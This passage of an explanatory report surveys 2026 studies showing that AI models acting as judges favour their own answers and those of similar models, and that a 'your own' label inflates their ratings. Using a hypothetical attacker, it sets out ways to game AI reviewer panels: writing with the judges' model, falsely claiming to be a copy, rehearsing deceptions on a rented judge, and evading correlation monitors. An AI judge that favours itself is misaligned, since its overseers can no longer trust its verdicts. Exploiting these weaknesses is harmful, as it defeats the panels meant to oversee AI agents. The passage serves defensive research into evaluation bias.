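Newer models also prefer their own answers when the quality of the answer is held fixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the two Qwen models, which wrote the lowest-ranked answers, ranked their own higher than the other models did.

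Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues couldn't determine which judges were closer to the truth. But a model that has learned something false about a drug will probably write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge, even if it doesn't recognise its own writing.

Computer code provides a clearer test, because a program either passes a check or fails it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to predict whether programs would pass. Most models were more likely to wrongly pass their own failing programs than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but such mistakes were rare, because it was right 97% of the time overall. The founder's situation is similar, since a copy that reviews the password software may miss the flaws that the first copy introduced.

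In a separate test of whether answers followed instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Precise marking criteria don't reliably prevent it either, although *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no self-preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 marked each other's answers against set criteria. That result covers only one pair of models.

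### Favouring similar models

Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues corrected for the accuracy of the models being judged and still found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models without letting any judge see its own answers. A family's answers got 55.1% support from judges of the same family and 48.3% from judges of other families. The difference of about 6.7 percentage points persisted after the researchers accounted for human opinions of the answers.

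Much of this preference may come from familiarity. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own model family as in answers from other models, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Mallory might therefore improve her chances by having the reviewers' own model write her application.

Awuni and colleagues also explain that comparing a Qwen judge's ratings of Qwen with its ratings of other model families can mislead. The judge looks heavily biased, partly because Qwen's answers are good. Comparing how different judges rate the same Qwen answers avoids this problem.

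### When a judge is told that the work is its own

An open market might display which model each agent runs on, which would let copies of the same model identify each other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a label. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

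Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. With labels, all ten judges gave higher marks to a selection described as "your own selection" than to one described as the work of another language model, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was just as large when the label was false, so an attacker could benefit by claiming to be a copy of the judge.

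Ansari and colleagues found no such increase when they showed judges the name of the model that wrote each medical answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model may not connect its product name with itself, whereas the phrase "your own" is unambiguous.

Vouching may also involve judging another agent's character. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A panel of AI judges may therefore agree with a model that wrongly describes itself as careful.

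These experiments measure favouritism in marks and ratings. They don't test whether a model would hide another instance's misconduct or protect it from being shut down, and a small bonus for a story outline is weak evidence about either.

### Shared mistakes under deception

Most of these figures come from ordinary test questions, so they don't show how many reviewers would fall for the same deliberate deception.

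*JuryProbe* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It gives panels of AI judges deliberately corrupted factual claims and examines how often the judges miss the same one. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, it also checks the panel's approvals against evidence. Mallory could go further than the researchers by first testing her claims on a rented copy of a judge model.

Hossain and colleagues simulated panels in which some judges failed together. When most judges failed on the same questions, the average correlation between their errors rose. But when the failures were concentrated in a smaller group, the average correlation could fall even as the majority verdict became less reliable. The panel looked more diverse because the affected judges were wrong on questions that the others got right. If Mallory found a message that fooled only the copies of one model, a forum that monitored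 the average correlation could mistake her attack for an improvement.

The best defence in that case was to count only support from judges outside the vulnerable group. Hossain and colleagues identified the group from a few questions with known answers, or from how strongly each judge's choice depended on the order of the two answers. Either method could miss a weakness that appears only in response to Mallory's message.
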